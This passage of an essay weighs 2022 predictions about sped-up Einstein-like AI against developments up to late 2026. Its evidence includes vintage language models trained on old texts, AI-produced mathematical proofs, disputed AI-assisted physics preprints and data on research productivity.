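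Häggström's optimistic guess is that there will be six more generations of Anthropic's models once self-improvement takes off. If so, the 14-day waits in the company's experiment would add up to 12 weeks, far less than the year or two that Amodei wanted. The 60 to 90 day waits in the proposed law would add up to between 12 and 18 months, so Häggström's complaint is justified against the experiment but much weaker against the law. These waits are in calendar time, which is the right unit for human inspectors because they get the same number of days however fast the model thinks.

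## Have AI systems begun to do what the sped-up Einstein was supposed to do?

Aaronson told Pinker in 2022 that one advantage of treating superintelligence as an engineering question was that time would almost certainly make the answer clearer. As companies enlarged their language models, people would find out whether the models formed useful pictures of the outside world and of themselves, rejected absurd premises and avoided contradicting themselves. The models might even learn to "generate original mathematical proofs and scientific hypotheses". By December 2026, AI systems had produced original proofs that a computer could check line by line. They had also helped to write new physics, though nothing with the standing of relativity. In research and software, their speed had so far increased the amount of work much more than measurable progress.

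### A model that has read nothing after 1911

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, described a test that closely resembles Aaronson's thought experiment. He suggested training an AI system on everything people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system able to do this would be "AGI", or artificial general intelligence. According to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), he expected AGI within five to eight years, but said that current systems solve only existing problems and don't produce hypotheses of this calibre. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asked whether a program that plays Go like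 a world champion could have invented the game.

Elon Musk thought the Einstein test set the bar too high. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports his objection that Einstein was a complete exception among humans, so a machine that matched him would be superintelligent. Musk's claim is stronger than Aaronson's third premise because it doesn't require the speed-up.

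In one respect, though, the test is easier than it looks. Training data up to 1911 would include Einstein's idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration, which he published in 1907, and Minkowski's four-dimensional version of special relativity, so the test would cover only Einstein's search for the field equations. A cutoff of 1904, the year Aaronson chose, would also require the model to find the ideas that started the search.

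Nobody can run the test on an ordinary language model, because its training data includes many accounts of relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a survey of models trained on historical text, warns that telling a modern model to forget does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much such knowledge can help. The researchers gave an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) pairs of rival explanations from the history of science. The model had to pick the explanation in each pair that reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. In one pair, distant exploding stars look fainter than astronomers expected either because dark energy is speeding up the expansion of the universe or because grey dust is dimming their light.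 The researchers also invented two episodes as controls. They tested each pair with the real names and again with every name replaced. Guessing would give the right answer half the time.

| Episode | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
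| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Without the names, the model did no better than chance overall. Relativity was the exception, because the model could recognise the expression 1/√(1 − v²) whatever the symbols were called. This is the factor by which a moving clock runs slow, in units where the speed of light is 1. The experiment used one fairly small model, and a stronger one might judge better. But it shows that changing the names is not enough to disguise relativity, so researchers who want a fair test have to train a new model.

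### Language models from the past

Several groups have trained "vintage" models from scratch on old documents. Trip Venturella trained Mr. Chatterbox on 28,035 British books published between 1837 and 1899, about 2.9 billion tokens of text (Willison, 2026, *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*). The model closest to Aaronson's starting point is *GPT-1905*, which was trained on about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers. Its training text covers Lorentz's theory of the electron and Planck's early work, but not special relativity. With 3.29 billion parameters, it is tiny compared with GPT-3, the model that started the 2022 debate, which had 175 billion.

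*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose training data ends two years before general relativity. On a set of school science questions, it does about as well as GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. Like other vintage models, it recalls only a modest share of the historical events from before its cutoff.

The largest of these models in April 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) explains that the training text stops at the end of 1930 because American copyright on older works has expired. That cutoff is far too late for Hassabis's test, so talkie's makers looked for other discoveries it couldn't have read about. They showed it some short computer programs in a modern language and asked it to write new ones. It succeeded only with one-line programs or small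 changes to the examples. In the best case, it saw a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests that it had some grasp of how to reverse an operation, but deriving the field equations is far harder.

Later knowledge can leak even into these models, because a library may give a modern book the wrong date or an old book may have a new introduction. An earlier version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version contained information about the division of Germany by the victors of the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that the vintage models gave correct answers about no more than 0.1% of later events under strict marking, or 0.9% under lenient marking. Even so, one misdated popular book about relativity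 could spoil the test for general relativity.

Transcribing old print is another problem. Old scanning software garbles the words so badly that, in Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model learned only 30% as efficiently as it did from a human transcription. Simple corrections raised this to 70%. Modern AI transcribers are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts. Training also gave talkie some modern habits, because its developers used a current Claude model to grade its answers while teaching it to hold a conversation.

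Language models need far more text than people do, which helps to explain why vintage models are so weak. Pinker wrote on Aaronson's blog in 2022 that GPT-3 had needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, to learn language, while children do quite well after three years. By the same reckoning, talkie was trained on the equivalent of about 4,000 years of speech. Einstein needed far less, so a vintage model might fail to find relativity for lack of text rather than lack of ability. It would also need the right text, and much of the physics Einstein relied on was in German, while GPT-1905 and talkie were trained mainly on English. Levine and colleagues think they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which was much weaker than the systems of 2026.

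### The missing leap

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Hassabis's company, expects language models to fail the test for another reason. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) starts from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as a cycle where a thinker leaps from experience to basic assumptions, deduces consequences from them, and checks those consequences against experience. Zahavy believes that AI systems are good at finding patterns and are rapidly mastering deduction, but have no way to make the leap.

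The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* sets out Zahavy's argument in more detail. AI models usually learn by comparing their predictions with reality and correcting the difference. But Newton's theory of gravity fitted nearly all the data, and astronomers had explained the oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan. A system trained only to reduce its errors would have added the planet too. Einstein instead imagined a person in free fall who felt no weight. Zahavy thinks this relied on an imagined bodily experience, and suggests giving AI systems a simulated world in which to try out such experiences.

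Zahavy is right that the data did not force anyone to abandon Newton's theory of gravity, but the theory also contradicted special relativity. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity does not allow any influence to travel faster than light. A system that checked the two theories against each other could have found this contradiction without a body or new data, though it would still have needed a good idea about how to resolve it.

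Zahavy also concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. Einstein had the falling-person idea in 1907 and spent most of the next eight years working out its consequences, including three years he lost after abandoning nearly correct equations. If Zahavy is right, a physicist with one excellent idea and a fast AI system might do such work in weeks.

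### Proofs that a computer can check

AI systems have made the clearest progress in mathematics, where nobody has to wait for an experiment. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their AI systems had solved nine of them, including two that had been open for 56 years, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). The systems combined language models with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. If Lean accepts a proof, an expert only has to check that the problem was stated correctly in Lean, which is much faster than checking a long proof.

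OpenAI has made larger claims. In September 2026 it announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. On 6 October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) says that the collection includes a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, another million-dollar problem. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians will need a long time to check those and decide which of the results matter.

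In November, Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) mentioned a new claim that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Such a claim means little until specialists or software have checked the proof.

Even the verified proofs answer questions that people had asked. NewsNowGR quotes the writer Giorgos Evangelopoulos, who says these systems are impressively good at finding a needle after someone else has built the barn and told them where to look. He thinks choosing which barns to build is still our job, and the more interesting half of it. The comparison is fair, but people had tried and failed for half a century to solve some of these problems.

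### Can they do physics?

Current AI systems are very good at physics problems with definite answers. Sky News Arabia reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in classical physics, quantum mechanics and cosmology. When its answers differed from those of the experts who wrote the problems, the experts sometimes found small mistakes in their own work.

Older scores may have been much too low for a similar reason. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that graders had marked wrong on physics tests and found only 12 real physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* The rest came from faults such as ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. On one test, a leading model's score rose from about 32% to 94% after the researchers removed the bad questions and counted a problem as solved if any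 of four attempts was right. Both changes make high scores easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. He says that interesting physics begins when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it, and that it isn't yet clear whether AI can do research from start to finish. The physicist Suvrat Raju told Sky News Arabia that the models lack "scientific taste", the ability to choose a question worth asking.

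The most ambitious attempt so far concerns quantum gravity, the unfinished project of reconciling general relativity with quantum mechanics. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint that he had written with a great deal of help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IO+ reports that the theory covers gravity in empty space and claims to give finite answers where earlier calculations gave infinite ones. It also reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes, and Einstein's equations at low energies. OpenAI supplied the computing power, and the model used about 400 million tokens. That is roughly 300 million words, which would take a person more than eleven years to speak aloud at eight hours a day. (Such totals usually include text that the model reads again and again, so it did not necessarily write that much.)

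The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems with the result that he attributed to the AI, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the preprint a "publicity stunt". Most of the results that IO+ lists are agreements with accepted physics, which any good rival theory would also have to show. Five days before the preprint appeared, Science 2.0 argued that physicists already have several mathematical frameworks for quantum gravity, such as string theory, but lack the experimental evidence to choose between them. If so, using AI to produce another candidate quickly does not remove the main obstacle.

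### Wolf and the straight-A student

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, warned in 2025 that people were confusing the ability to excel as a student with the ability to do original research. In *The Einstein AI Model*, Wolf describes himself as a student who got top marks everywhere and could predict the exam questions. When he started a doctorate, he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. He couldn't come up with ideas that weren't already in books, apart from fairly useless variations on known theories, and he found it very hard to question what he had learned. Wolf thinks that AI companies are building models that resemble this kind of student. The models answer difficult questions well but, unlike Einstein, don't challenge the assumptions behind them.

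Wolf's essay came out before the results on Erdős's problems, which are hard to reconcile with it. The models went beyond the exam student in one way, by answering questions whose answers nobody knew, and a proof that had eluded people for 56 years is not a useless variation. But none of these examples shows a model discovering that a whole field has been asking the wrong question. Most scientists never do that either, so Wolf's standard distinguishes Einstein from other physicists at least as much as people from machines.

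There is more direct evidence about ordinary research. In 2022 Aaronson asked Davis to imagine fast thinkers that produce a publishable computer science paper at each click of a button. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two AI papers that had not yet come out. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with a different model led to a similar outcome. Two papers are very little evidence, and authors may be hard to please about their own subject. Still, the agents managed the engineering but failed on the part of the work that takes the most judgement.

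An older system, the Sakana AI Scientist, writes whole papers without human help. IO+ reports that in one independent evaluation 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors, yet workshop reviewers scored one AI-written manuscript above the average human threshold for acceptance. Reviewers accept many unremarkable papers, so this score is compatible with Davis's prediction that a fast but mediocre scientist would mostly produce mediocre work.

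### More work, but how much more progress?

Pinker predicted that faster scientists would not speed up science by the same factor. Sky News Arabia describes a small example. A researcher asked ChatGPT and Claude for ideas in high-energy physics, then let them choose a topic and write a paper together. The models finished a draft within hours, but people needed weeks to check the calculations. Unless the checking also gets faster, a model that wrote the draft in one second would finish the paper only hours sooner.

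Laboratories can avoid some of this delay by giving AI control of the equipment. At Yale, Logan Wright's group lets Claude adjust the shape of laser pulses, fire them at a rubidium atom and collect the data. The News International reports that one night's run can produce a week's worth of human work, a speed-up of roughly five to seven times. Wright's group chose this experiment because machines can control every part of it. Wright expects that AI will soon design an experiment that no human understands. It would be hard to say what anyone had learned from such an experiment.

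Software offers better statistics, because programmers leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) presents their findings.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what might lie behind these numbers. Suppose that the coding in a project became 2.8 times as fast and that whole projects became 1.3 times as fast. If f is the share of the original time that people spent on coding, then

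1 / ((1 − f) + f/2.8) = 1.3

and f is about 0.36. The other 64% would be work that AI did not speed up, such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to agree. On that assumption, even instant coding would make projects only 1.56 times as fast. The real figures are messier, since more coding activity doesn't always mean faster coding, and programmers may learn to hand over more of the remaining work. The missing downloads are a separate limit, because people don't have more time to use software just because there is more of it.

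AI companies have the strongest reasons to turn faster work into faster progress, and they use their own best models to do it. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. But it found no sustained doubling in its pace of development. Amodei said the same month that AI was advancing "drastically faster". Both can be true, since progress can speed up a lot without doubling, and a recent change may not show up in the data yet. Even a doubling, though, would be very small compared with a factor of 1,000.

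### How the 2022 claims have fared

Pinker said that AI was not heading towards a sped-up Einstein, and he was right that nobody was copying Einstein's brain. On Aaronson's blog, he wrote that the likely path was to train a neural network on billions of physics problems and their solutions and hope that it would absorb the patterns. His description was quite good. Developers do train models on huge numbers of problems, though they also reward them for reaching correct answers by their own reasoning. Pinker plainly doubted that this approach would lead to anything like Einstein's abilities. He underestimated how well it would work for solving set problems, but he still has a good case about finding new principles, and Hassabis agreed with him on that point as recently as February 2026.

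Pinker's expectation of separate gadgets for separate jobs has held up less well, since the most widely used AI systems are general ones. A version of the model that helped with quantum gravity also helped the historian Mark Humphries identify the artist behind an unsigned sketchbook from 1808. According to IO+, the model found a travel journal by the likely artist through a citation in a doctoral dissertation, and Humphries then confirmed the match from the handwriting. Pinker also observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate one, but this was out of date within a year. In 2023 a New York law firm submitted a brief containing several cases that ChatGPT had invented, which showed that people were using such programs for real work and that his doubts about them had some basis.

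In their July exchange, Pinker said he thought machines were years, if not decades, from driving better than people. Aaronson replied that the best prototypes, such as Waymo's, already seemed nearly as safe as human drivers in cities they had mapped in detail, and that regulation and public fear would slow their adoption. Waymo's driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several American cities, but most cars still have human drivers. Pinker also predicted that nobody would cure cancer by training a network on half a trillion diseases and their cures, and so far nobody has done so.

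Some commenters made more specific predictions. One, anon85, doubted that larger models of GPT's design could solve new problems in mathematics or programming. If they could reach superhuman ability, he wrote, "the world will turn upside down in short order". Models descended from GPT now solve new problems in both subjects, though their makers have changed the training as well as the size. The upheaval he described has not happened yet. Boaz Barak expected people to work with machines on specific tasks, and doubted that a machine which proved theorems would change how most people see themselves. He pointed out that most people have never heard of Terence Tao, one of the best living mathematicians. So far Barak's forecast looks more accurate than anon85's.

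Aaronson returned to the subject in 2024, when a reader complained that GPT-style systems had read the whole internet without finding a single new insight. In *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, he compared this to being disappointed in a five-year-old who does mathematics and physics only as well as an average doctoral student. He said later in the thread that many human scientists improve their technique until they can solve important unsolved problems, and that AI was on a similar path. Within two years, he was proved largely right about mathematics. By September 2026, he had written that the Singularity had started.

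Aaronson's larger claim in 2022, that a population of sped-up geniuses would become the world's main intellectual force, was about minds that nobody has built. Today's systems are fast and numerous, as those minds would be, but they are not copies of people who had already shown that they could choose good problems. In the cases above, people still chose most of the questions and did much of the checking. He had expected the original humans to have little to do but understand and apply the results. Checking one draft physics paper took weeks, so that work could occupy many people.
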